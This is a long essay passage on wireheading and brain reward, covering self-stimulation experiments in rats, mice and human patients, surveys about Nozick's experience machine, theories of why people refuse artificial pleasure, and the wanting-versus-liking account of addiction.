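The effect of stimulation depended on the site. In an early attempt to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes, stimulation at 36 sites made rats seek more, stimulation at 11 made them avoid the pedal, and the rest had no effect on motivation.

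A rat in a small box might press the pedal repeatedly out of compulsion, without seeking the current. Olds tested this possibility with a maze that had the pedal at the far end. The most informative runs were the first of each day, before the rats had received any current that day. These runs averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. By the end of the test, the rats ran as fast as equally hungry rats running for food. So they remembered the current overnight and sought it.

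Rats would also endure pain to get the stimulation. Olds placed pedals on either side of a grid that gave painful shocks to the feet, and allowed only three stimulations at one pedal before the rat had to cross to the other. Well-fed rats crossed for stimulation at shock levels that stopped rats that hadn't eaten for a day from running for food. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went back to pressing at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area seems to have become satiated, since it pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24.

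The effect of the current also depended on where the electrode was placed. At some sites, rats pressed faster when they were hungry, as they would if the pedal delivered food. At others, testosterone raised the rate, and these tended to be sites where hunger lowered it. Olds inferred that the brain has separate reward systems for food, sex and so on, and that an electrode can reach one without the others. A hungry rat stimulated at a hunger-sensitive site may therefore be getting something like the reward for eating without having eaten.

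Researchers still disagree about which cells make the stimulation rewarding. Rats work especially hard for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a bundle of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus between the brainstem and the front of the brain. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, note that the fibres there that respond most readily to brief pulses do not use dopamine. For a long time the usual explanation was that these fibres produce reward by exciting dopamine neurons further along. Pallikaras and Shizgal think instead that the brain has at least two routes to reward, one through dopamine neurons and one around them, which join later. Their main evidence is that a drug that prolongs the action of dopamine affected rats' effort differently depending on whether they were working for electrical current or for light that excited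 only dopamine neurons. If Pallikaras and Shizgal are right, we cannot tell from a rat's lever pressing, even at 5,000 presses an hour, which signal in its brain is the reward.

### Stimulation or food

*Dopamine and Beyond* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) reports that rats will pursue stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle in preference to food and water. Some early experiments even reported that rats starved themselves for it, but those experiments are a poor basis for any general claim. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues, 2015) notes that the early experiments used a complicated schedule of food deprivation, and that later experiments produced similar results with other new and stressful signals in place of brain stimulation. The feeding schedule and the stress may have caused at least part of the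 starvation.

Furlanetti and colleagues stimulated the same bundle in 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food and water always available. The rats ate about 25 per cent less for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6 per cent of their weight, then regained it while the stimulation continued. They drank as much water and sugar solution as before. On the first day they moved around their cages about four times as much as usual, which may explain some of the weight loss.

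A rat with a pedal might not look after itself as well as Furlanetti's rats did. They received the current whether they ate, slept or explored, whereas a rat at a pedal gives up stimulation for as long as it spends eating. No particular action brought on the constant current, so credit assignment had no action to reinforce. The team also set the strength of the current just below the level that caused side effects such as circling, without reference to how hard the rats would work for it. The experiment does make it unlikely that stimulation simply abolishes the appetite for food. If a rat at a pedal neglects its food, the more likely reason is that pressing and eating compete for its time.

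### Mice that could choose

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip. Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers add a gene for a light-sensitive protein to one type of neuron, then shine light through an implanted fibre to make only those neurons fire. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) found that mice would learn to press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light. Mice that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice did not. When the researchers changed the number of presses required for each burst of light, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed, as if to keep the stimulation at a certain level.

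A mouse with only one lever has little else to do, but in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) gave mice a choice of two. One lever delivered a drop of a tasty fat solution, and the other delivered two short bursts of light to the dopamine neurons. The mice were not short of food. After training with both levers, 27 of 68 mice preferred the fat, 13 preferred the light and 28 had no clear preference. The light released about as much dopamine in the mice that preferred the fat as in those that preferred the light. The dopamine response to the cue before each reward did predict a mouse's choice, and Pascoli and colleagues interpret this response as the value that the mouse had learned to attach to that reward.

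The mice's choice depended heavily on the strength of the stimulation. When the researchers gave 27 mice thirty bursts of light instead of two, 14 switched their preference to the light, seven had preferred it all along, and six still preferred the fat.

These mice also allow a test of the influential idea that artificial dopamine, such as that produced by drugs, acts as a prediction error that never goes away. If the light, unlike the dieter's sweets, forces an error of 10 every time, whatever the animal expects, then with α at 0.5 the learned value goes 5, 10, 15, 20 and keeps rising. The lever should eventually beat any natural reward. Pascoli and colleagues gave 29 mice at least 500 more trials with the weaker light over about a month. The dopamine response to the light's cue did not grow, and the mice that had no preference at the start moved slightly towards the fat. When the researchers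 withheld light that a mouse expected, its dopamine dipped, as it does when expected juice fails to arrive. The light seems to have acted more like a reward of a fixed size, which the mice had learned to expect, than like a prediction error that never goes away.

Next, the researchers added a risk of mild foot shocks. When only the light was available, 52 of 124 mice kept pressing and 72 largely stopped. How often a mouse had pressed before the shocks did not predict whether it would stop. In a separate test of 27 mice that preferred the strong light to the fat, 18 switched to the fat once the light carried a risk of shock. Of the mice that kept pressing despite the shocks when only the light was available, between 10 and 15 per cent chose the fat when they had the option.

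Another mouse study from 2026, *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, also found that some animals persist and others give up. The two groups had earlier been willing to work about equally hard for the light. Pascoli's mice came from one inbred strain and were tested in identical boxes, yet only some persisted. They were nearly identical genetically, so differences in their genes can hardly explain this. Pascoli and colleagues suspect lasting differences in which genes are active.

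### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began stimulating patients' brains in the 1950s. He regarded schizophrenia as a disorder of emotion and hoped to treat it by stimulating regions involved in emotion. The review *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* says that his patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area but that the treatment did not work well. His group had little experience of implanting electrodes, and complications such as infections and seizures were common at first.

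Some of this work was abusive. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes an experiment that Heath's group published in 1963. The researchers implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and classed the sites as "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave him a lever and a button, then kept changing which electrode each one activated and how strong the current was, much as others had done with rats, monkeys and dolphins. They called him "clearly nonnormal" and did not report that he had consented or understood the purpose. Koivuniemi and Otto count this as mind control, by which they mean deliberately changing someone's behaviour through brain stimulation without consent.

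In 1972 Heath implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old gay man, known as B-19, who had epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* recounts that Heath implanted them for other reasons, then used them to test whether pleasurable stimulation would get the man to have sex with a female prostitute. Heath considered the attempt a success. Mind Hacks describes B-19 as consenting, but a suicidal patient cannot easily refuse his psychiatrist, and Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality, which needed no treatment. The case is also weak evidence, because a man in that position had strong reason to report what his doctor hoped to hear.

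*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, another of Heath's papers from 1963, described two patients who could stimulate themselves, and reported that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Popular accounts of blissful patients tend to leave this out. The other reasons might include relief from discomfort, curiosity about an odd sensation, or an urge that each press renews. Rats can't report what they feel, so the pressing rates in Olds's experiments measure how strongly the current made them repeat an action, but not whether they enjoyed it.

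The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp doubted that the rats enjoyed the stimulation, or at least that enjoyment was its main effect, because he thought that the medial forebrain bundle drives eager anticipation and that enjoying a reward depends on different circuits. The theory of wanting and liking makes the same distinction. His view fits what Olds saw after the first burst of current, when the rats sniffed in every corner and handled everything in their path. Animals do this when they are looking for something, and it would be surprising if a satisfied animal did it.

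Stimulation can also produce good feelings. José Delgado, a contemporary of Heath's, stimulated the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, in a reserved man with epilepsy. Within half a minute the man was talking more than twice as much, and he then joked and sang loudly in a flamenco style while tapping his hand. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes. Delgado's team repeated this in three sessions, and Koivuniemi and Otto object that there is no record that the man agreed to it. He had no button, so nobody knows whether he would have pressed one. Unlike Heath's two patients, who chose to press but were not always happy about it, he was evidently happy without having chosen anything.

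### A woman who asked her family to take the control away

The best-documented case of compulsive use in a person is a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) reported that the current also gave her erotic sensations. According to the passages Mind Hacks quotes, she ran the device at three-quarters of its maximum strength and often added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her without bringing her to orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her hygiene and her family, developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

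At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years, her compulsive use became associated with anxiety attacks, a sense of detachment from herself, bouts of drinking too much water, and almost complete inactivity. The sensations seem to have been pleasurable, at least at first, so this is not a pure case of pressing without pleasure. But when she asked her family to limit her access, she was evidently judging the habit by something other than how the next burst would feel.

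She may not have been triggering her reward circuitry directly, although the story suggests she was. Her electrode was in a part of the thalamus that relays touch and other bodily sensations to the cortex. While it was on, the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling, as expected if the current was interfering with those pathways. The current may have produced something like a sexual sensation, which her reward circuitry then rewarded in the ordinary way. If so, she intervened closer to the sensory end of a chain like the one that runs from sugar on the tongue to the reward signal.

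### Elation as a side effect

Present-day deep brain stimulation sends continuous pulses to a chosen brain region, at settings the medical team programs from outside the body. Surgeons in Amsterdam have placed the electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) whose intrusive fears and rituals had not responded to other treatment. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 of these patients for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015).

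Seven of the patients had spells of unusually high spirits, lasting about two days, after someone changed their stimulation settings, usually by raising the voltage. Most enjoyed those days and wished they had lasted longer, but two thought their energy and good mood had been a bit "too much". Five patients noticed a stronger sex drive. Three took it as the return of a natural desire that OCD had suppressed, while the other two felt it was not normal and did not fit them. People can apparently feel a desire caused by an electrode without regarding it as their own.

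The patients' wish that their good mood had lasted fits Byrnes's weak wireheading drive but is far from the strong one. They had no button to produce elation, and nobody asked them to give anything up for it.

Fourteen of the 18 patients became more interested in the world around them. They followed the news and made plans, and one man arranged to go to university twenty years after OCD had kept him from going. One woman said she finally had time for friends but had none. Another, to her own regret, cared less about people than before. Mostly, though, continuous stimulation of the nucleus accumbens left people wanting the things people usually want. De Haan and colleagues attribute much of the change to reduced anxiety. They caution that they had no comparison group, so other successful treatments might have had the same effect. As with Furlanetti's rats, the patients received the pulses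 whatever they did, so nothing they cared about had to compete with pressing a button.

Surgeons have also stimulated the human counterpart of the medial forebrain bundle in people with severe depression. Pallikaras and Shizgal report fast and lasting relief in many of them, and quick relapses when the current stopped. However, longer randomised trials have not yet shown a clear advantage over sham stimulation. Problems occasionally occur when patients can operate the device themselves. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who discovered that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a feeling like morphine, and grew fond of it.

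### How far a few patients can stand for people in general

Doctors publish cases like Portenoy's because they are striking, and a case report doesn't show how many patients had a similar device and used it sensibly. The figure of seven in 18 from the Amsterdam interviews isn't an estimate of how often elation occurs either, because De Haan and colleagues deliberately looked for varied experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients because theirs had been unusual.

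All these people were also ill, most of them badly. Like a rat in a bare box, someone with constant pain or suicidal depression has less to lose by spending the day at a dial, and may also get relief from it that a healthy person wouldn't need. Having an alternative seemed to matter for Pascoli's mice, since a drop of fat was enough to draw many of them away from a lever that gave them shocks. A healthy person with work and friends would probably be harder to capture than Portenoy's patient was.

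A counterargument, perhaps the stronger one, is that no surgeon in the modern cases was trying to produce as much reward as possible. In Olds's rats, moving the electrode from the front of the forebrain to the upper brainstem raised the rate of pressing from about 200 an hour to as many as 7,000. With a longer burst, most of Pascoli's mice showed a preference that only a minority had shown with a shorter one. A device designed to be irresistible might be far more compelling than a side effect of pain treatment. The human cases show that self-stimulation can take over a person's life, and they provide little reason to think that most people would be safe from it.

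### Self-stimulation and the four standards

Pedal pressing gives the signal standard only limited support. The current provides reward and nothing else, but a rat may press the pedal only because the pedal itself has gained value, as lollipops did for the girl in Turner's example. Better evidence comes from animals that know both options and give up an ordinary reward for a stronger artificial one, as most of Pascoli's mice did when the light was strong. Even the six that kept choosing the fat may not have been turning down a larger reward, because nobody knows how the dopamine released by the light compares with the reward from the fat.

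The most extreme cases look different, though, when the signal standard is applied over a lifetime. A rat that starved at the pedal would do badly by that standard, as would the imagined electrode owner who stopped eating, because death ends the signal. The same reasoning complicates the case of Portenoy's patient. Her plea to her family seems to show loyalty to something besides reward, but someone who cared only about reward might have made the same plea if she could see that the habit was making her anxious and idle.

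The mouse results are the most useful evidence on the prediction standard, which is whether learned values are accurate. Most of the mice did fairly well. Stronger light raised the value of its cue, extra training with weak light did not inflate it, and a risk of shock lowered it. The exceptions were the mice that kept choosing light despite the shocks, whose response to the cue hardly changed. Pascoli and colleagues are probably right to see this as a failure to update. Even if the light was worth a shock to these mice, an accurate learner should have lowered its value somewhat if the shocks hurt at all. No comparable results exist for people, though Portenoy's patient correctly predicted how the next burst would feel and seems to have been badly wrong about the next two years.

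The objects standard, by which people pursue the kinds of things that brought them reward in the past, fits the Amsterdam patients well, since they went back to friends, study and the news. It fits less well when stimulation competes with such things. The woman with the thalamic electrode neglected her family, and a rat that prefers electrical stimulation to food has given up something it first learned to want when hungry. A defender of the standard could reply that the pedal has also brought reward, but if the standard is read that loosely, almost any behaviour would meet it.

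Nearly all the evidence on the pleasure standard consists of presses for stimulation, which don't always indicate enjoyment. The stimulation was clearly pleasant for Delgado's singing patient and most of the elated patients in Amsterdam, but Heath's two patients sometimes pressed for other reasons. Their cases show that people can repeatedly choose direct brain stimulation without enjoying it, though two patients are too few to show how often this happens.

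## Why most people say they would refuse artificial pleasure

Very few people have had a working electrode in their reward circuitry, so researchers have mostly studied attitudes to artificial pleasure by asking about hypothetical devices. Most people say they would refuse them, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and people can refuse for reasons that have little to do with reward.

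### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) describes the best-known of these devices, a tank in which a person floats while electrodes stimulate her brain. They give her the experiences she has chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and she believes they are real. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody outside needs her.

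Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not only experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, many want contact with something deeper than a world built by other people. He then imagined other machines to meet such wishes, including one that would turn users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and another that would produce in the world whatever results they would have achieved themselves. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live people's lives for them.

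His target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. For decades philosophers considered the argument nearly conclusive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Dan Weijers listed 28 scholars who had written that it refutes hedonism. Whether it does depends on what is good for people, and people could be wrong about that. To learn whether people are aligned with their reward circuitry, we only need to know whether they would refuse, and why.

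In 1989, Nozick returned to the question of why people would refuse. He described a man whose critics and friends only pretend to admire his art, whose wife is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him. The man never finds out, and his life feels wonderful. But he enjoys the admiration because he believes it is real, and he wants it to be real.

The experience machine simulates a friend, and the customer's reward circuitry responds to the simulated friend much as it would to a real one, so the machine isn't strictly a wireheading device. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a machine closer to wireheading, which provides pleasure greater than that of orgasm for the rest of an abnormally long life.

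### What people say when asked

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 chose reality. Philosophers gave similar answers in a 2020 PhilPapers survey. *Survey Results* reports that 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents said or leaned towards saying they would not enter the machine, 13 per cent that they would, and 10 per cent gave some other answer. In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's organisers later wondered whether they should have asked if entering was rational. They had instead asked philosophers to predict their own behaviour.

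Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. In his scenario, as retold by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a stranger comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave versions of this scenario to groups of 24 students. Some read that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

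Weijers wrote a scenario about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. Boris must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and 82 students said which would be better for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short description of the machine with one of a pill that changes how good a person feels but not how she perceives the world.

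| Survey | Choice | Favoured the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| PhilPapers | Enter the machine | 13% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or be rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Machine or reality for Boris | 55% |
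| Rowland | Machine or reality for Boris, equally happy in both | 10% |

### Distrust, habit and care about reality

Some people refuse because they don't accept the scenario as described. In Weijers's study, about a third of the students who turned down Nozick's machine gave a reason that Nozick had ruled out. Some said the machine might break, and others said they had responsibilities to their families, although everyone in the scenario is free to plug in. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario or rejected part of it, compared with 39 per cent of other people. If we exclude the students in Weijers's study who gave such reasons, about 77 per cent of the rest still refused. This figure assumes that people can report their real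 reasons, which Weijers doubts.

Another possible cause is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard thought his results pointed to this bias, since many people were content to stay when they imagined they were already in the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still blames status quo bias, along with aversion to risk, and points out that users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning in experiences they know are simulated.

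The evidence for status quo bias is weaker than summaries of it suggest. The encyclopedia's figure of only 13 per cent choosing reality once they imagined being in the machine comes from the prison version, and three students out of 24 choosing prison tells us little about how people feel about reality. Status quo bias can't explain the gap between prison and Monaco, because the machine was the status quo in both. As Rowland points out, De Brigard's scenarios turn the bias in the machine's favour rather than removing it. If the bias were all that mattered, one would expect nearly everyone to stay in the machine, but only 59 per cent did in a version that said only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew.

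Weijers changed Nozick's scenario into Boris's in steps, so his results show roughly how much each change mattered. Rewriting the scenario to leave less room for distrust and other distractions raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added about 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12. Only the last step was meant to neutralise the status quo, but it also told readers that the machine had worked well for Boris for years. On these figures, habit therefore accounts for at most a modest part of the refusals. Fear of the unfamiliar is harder to isolate because all three changes probably reduced it.

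*Experience machine experiments* reports Basil Smith's argument that people who prefer the life they have may simply want to keep their relationships, which could be quite rational rather than a bias. Smith put a reversed scenario to a more varied sample in two countries, telling people that they were already in the machine and stressing that life in reality would mean starting again. 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine. A woman who imagines staying may be thinking of her sister, even though the story implies that her sister is a simulation. If so, she is attached to particular people rather than to reality in general.

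Rowland's survey comes closest to isolating how much people care about reality. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real life for Boris, and seven of the other eight either seem to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the encyclopedia considers a severe flaw. It is a flaw, but Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. People who thought so would also have split about evenly between the two options, rather than mostly choosing the real life.

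A newer experiment involves no machine. Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, planned to have 1,500 people decide on behalf of another participant, Alex, who would receive two books with handwritten notes to him from their authors. The notes could be genuine or fake, and nobody could tell which by looking. Participants chose how much of a surprise bonus Alex should lose to get the genuine notes, both when he would find out which he had and when he never would. According to *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Arrieta Zefferino, 42 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of what he believed, 22 per cent treated it as depending only on what he believed, and 29 per cent cared about both. Most participants still thought the truth mattered when nobody had to trust a strange technology or give up a familiar life.

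So people do seem to care about reality, but many would give it up for enough pleasure. One person in ten chose the machine for Boris when he would be equally happy either way, and more than half did when it would make him much happier. Rowland explains this by saying that many people value both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure.

About half of people accepted the pill, while far fewer accepted the experience machine. This is surprising if people object to tampering with reward, because the pill acts much closer to the reward signal. The encyclopedia warns against comparing the two directly, because the pill's user loses feelings that fit her circumstances, while the machine's user loses contact with the world. But that difference suggests that people mind losing their friends and their work more than they mind getting their pleasure from a chemical.

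### How reward could train a refusal

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that even the wish to stay in reality comes from pleasure, because the desire for pleasure shapes every other desire. The encyclopedia's objection is that people who refuse the machine are choosing less pleasure, so Silverstein has to assume unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist. This is a good objection to the view that people secretly aim at pleasure, but it doesn't count against the view that past rewards trained people to want other things. The brain's learning rule suggests several ways that could happen.

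One explanation has to do with what a person is thinking about when a reward arrives. Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, whatever is on the person's mind gains value, but the exact timing matters. He imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches him in the back. If he associated the pain with whatever he was thinking at that instant, he would come to dread the programme. Byrnes thinks that his attention mostly moves to the pain and its likely cause before the learning happens. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he adds that if credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the surprise, the reward signal itself is a poor candidate for gaining value. A student who suddenly understands a proof is thinking about the proof, and perhaps about telling her teacher, not about the reward signal in her brain.

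She may read about her brainstem later, but blocking, the effect that kept Kamin's rats from learning about a sound, should then keep the idea of a reward signal from gaining much value. Suppose the reward she expects is the sum of the learned values of all the ideas in her mind, and each idea then gains half of the prediction error. She has eaten candy since childhood, so "candy" is worth 10, the same as the reward she gets from it. "Signal in my brain" is a new idea worth 0. The first row of the table shows what happens when she eats candy with both ideas in mind.

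| What happens | Expected reward | Actual reward | Prediction error | Gain for "signal in my brain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She eats candy as usual | 10 + 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| She had both ideas before her first candy | 0 + 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| A device raises the reward from the candy to 30 | 10 + 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

In the first case, she learns that the signal accompanies the candy and may find this interesting, but the idea of the signal doesn't attract her. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" because the first idea to predict a reward keeps the credit. In the second case, the two ideas share the credit equally. The order in which people learn things could therefore affect what they end up wanting, and children taste sweets many years before they hear of dopamine.

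The third case shows that blocking works only while the reward is no larger than expected, and a strong drug or an electrode would presumably make it much larger. So blocking may explain why learning about the reward signal doesn't make people want it, but not why anyone would keep refusing after trying it. Byrnes offers the comparison as an analogy, and a rat hearing a sound is very different from a person thinking about her own brain.

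Byrnes's indifference to cocaine fits the same account. He has never taken the drug, and knowing that it would give him intense feelings doesn't make him want it. But he is only neutral about cocaine, while most people turn down the experience machine. The difference probably comes from the other things they imagine. Someone picturing the tank may also picture her children growing up without her, or a surgeon opening her skull, and years of experience have given those thoughts strong values. If the promised pleasure counts for almost nothing and her children count for a great deal, she will refuse even if she has no attachment to reality itself. Byrnes also argues that the same course of action can seem desirable or undesirable depending on how a person thinks about it. This would help explain why people answer so differently when asked about a tank, a pill and the future of a man called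 Boris. If he is right, people may have no settled view of artificial pleasure that a better survey could uncover.

A reader of Byrnes's work doubted that reward could teach anyone to care about reality. The reader argued that a rather stupid agent trained with a reward button would enjoy videos of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and one cleverer still would want the wire behind it. The reader concluded that people must get their concern for reality from evolution or from imitating others. Byrnes replied that no reward follows the video, so an agent that keeps learning soon learns that the video isn't the real button. Byrnes added that an agent that already loves the button would see cutting into the wall to reach the wire as destroying something it cares about.

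This reply covers fakes that disappoint, but nobody could learn from experience to dislike a perfect fake, because it never disappoints. People might extend to it what they learned from worse fakes. Most of the deceptions a person knows about were discovered by her or someone else, often painfully. She could therefore have learned to attach a negative value to the idea of being fooled, even in cases where she would never find out. This may be why Nozick's deceived artist troubles readers, though I know of no experiment that has tested the idea.

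The same reader asked about a drug that would make a mathematician feel as if she had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and expected her to refuse it. The problem was open at the time, and a proof produced with AI followed in November 2026. Byrnes answered that solving it isn't an innate drive. He guessed that she wants to solve it because of two drives that are innate, curiosity and the wish for other people's admiration, and he imagined how she would respond to a series of offers:

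- A pill that will lead her to work out something important and win the admiration of people who matter to her, though not for the Riemann hypothesis. She accepts, supposing that she will solve some other problem.
- A pill that gives her a false memory of having solved it. She refuses, because she would have neither the understanding nor the admiration.
- A pill that gives her the same good feeling and nothing else. She says that this sounds like cocaine, and refuses.
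- A secret copy of the solution, which she may publish as her own. Some mathematicians accept and others refuse.

Byrnes explains the split over the last offer by saying that people's innate social reactions depend on what they are thinking, so the mathematician may not find admiration very rewarding if she knows she hasn't earned it. These are guesses about an imaginary person, and the first looks doubtful. If the brain credits rewards to whatever a person is thinking about, someone who has spent twenty years on the Riemann hypothesis should have come to care about that problem in particular, and might not accept another in its place. Giving her the proof would be a small test of her motives. She could satisfy her curiosity by reading it, so if she were still sorry that she hadn't found it herself, curiosity was not her only motive.

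### Values that protect themselves

Quintin Pope has a bolder explanation for why people don't want to wirehead. The brain slowly prunes unused circuits, so a circuit that steers a person towards situations in which she will use it again should last longer than one that doesn't. Pope infers that most of the circuits people keep, including those behind their values, act in ways that help preserve them. If wireheading gave a person far more reward than friendship ever had, her brain would be likely to prune the circuits that make her value friendship. Those circuits therefore turn her against wireheading before she tries it.

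Pope thinks this would also explain why childhood shapes people's values so strongly, since early values influence which later ones a person adopts. Someone who learned as a child not to steal, and who later hears the utilitarian argument for robbing a bank to help the poor, might reject utilitarianism, apply it only to questions such as which charity to support, or choose a version that includes a rule against theft. In each case, her decisions about stealing would still depend on the older value.

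One reader found the claim about self-preserving circuits too strong and suggested that simple curiosity could explain some of what Pope describes, such as people's reluctance to lose the variety of the present world. Pope says his picture is simplified, because the brain assembles a somewhat different set of circuits for each situation rather than choosing among fixed ones.

Pruning also seems to predict that people would resist changes they don't mind. In an essay on desires and wireheading, Byrnes writes that he prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. If all values protected themselves, he should be at least somewhat reluctant to lose his taste for chocolate too. A simpler explanation is that he judges each future by his present values, like Demski's second agent, and by those values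 a change in his favorite ice cream hardly matters. Some values would then appear to defend themselves even though no circuit tends to preserve itself. Pope's account might still be right about the brain, but the refusal to wirehead is not much evidence for it.

### Misalignment or missing experience

Suppose a safe machine would give a woman far more reward than her present life, and she feels no pull towards it. By the prediction standard, she is misaligned because the value she has learned for the machine is too low. But she may be wrong only through inexperience, like someone who has never tasted a mango. If a few hours in the machine would correct the value, it seems misleading to describe her refusal as a conflict with her reward circuitry, because she has not yet received the rewards from which she would learn.

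No survey can settle this, even one in which participants read that they have lived in a machine all along. Reading this doesn't give a student the values that someone would learn by living in one, for the same reason that reading about cocaine doesn't give Byrnes a craving. The answers show how people judge a description using the values they have now.

Researchers would have to provide the reward to find out more. They could give volunteers several short sessions with a safe device, measure how hard each person would work for the next one, and let the effects wear off before offering a lifetime's supply, with guarantees for the volunteer's health and family. If people felt a growing pull and most of them now accepted, their earlier refusals would seem to have come from inexperience. If the pull grew to match the reward and they still refused, they would be turning down a reward whose value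 they had learned firsthand, which would be strong evidence against the signal standard. If the pull stayed near zero despite a strong reward signal, their learned values would have failed to update, and inexperience would no longer be an excuse for the error. Identifying either of the last two results would require a measure of reward that doesn't depend on what people choose, and neuroscientists don't yet agree on one.

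Acceptance would also be hard to interpret, because a volunteer who says yes after ten sessions may have learned how good the experience is, or the sessions may have weakened her attachment to everything else. Researchers could check by asking her before and after the sessions how much she would give up for her children, her friends and her work. If those answers stayed the same and only her view of the device changed, she probably learned how good the experience is. If she now cared less about her children, her acceptance would not show that her first refusal was a mistake, since she had based it on values that the device later changed.

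Nobody is likely to run this experiment, and the real cases are harder to interpret. The experience of Second Life users suggests that familiarity can make an artificial world more attractive, but they chose to go there. The woman with the thalamic electrode knew what the current felt like when she begged her family to limit her access to it, though she soon demanded it back. Better evidence comes from people who have taken a powerful drug many times, still feel drawn to it and turn it down anyway, because inexperience can't explain their refusal.

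## Addiction as wanting without liking

Inexperience can't explain why someone returns to a drug she has already taken hundreds of times. The neuroscientist A. David Redish, in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), remarks that everybody recognises addiction but that it is hard to define. The most revealing case for the question of alignment is someone who keeps taking a drug that is ruining her life even though she sincerely wants to stop.

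Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed in 1993 that addicted people come to want a drug far more than they like it. For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) point out that this doesn't explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also doesn't explain why many people relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over.

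### Measuring wanting and liking

Researchers judge how much a rat likes a taste from its facial reactions, since rats can't report it. Sweet tastes make human babies lick their lips and bitter ones make them gape, and rats react in much the same way. The experimenter delivers the liquid into the rat's mouth through a small tube, so the reaction doesn't depend on whether the rat would make an effort to get it. To measure wanting, researchers record that effort, such as how readily the rat approaches a reward or how hard it works for one. With people, they can ask for separate ratings of craving and pleasure, or record how strongly a drug cue holds a person's attention.

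Robinson and Berridge usually put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean something narrower than the everyday word. They mean a pull, usually triggered by a cue, that a person can feel even while believing she would be better off without the thing. The term excludes considered wishes, such as a dieter's wish to be healthy.

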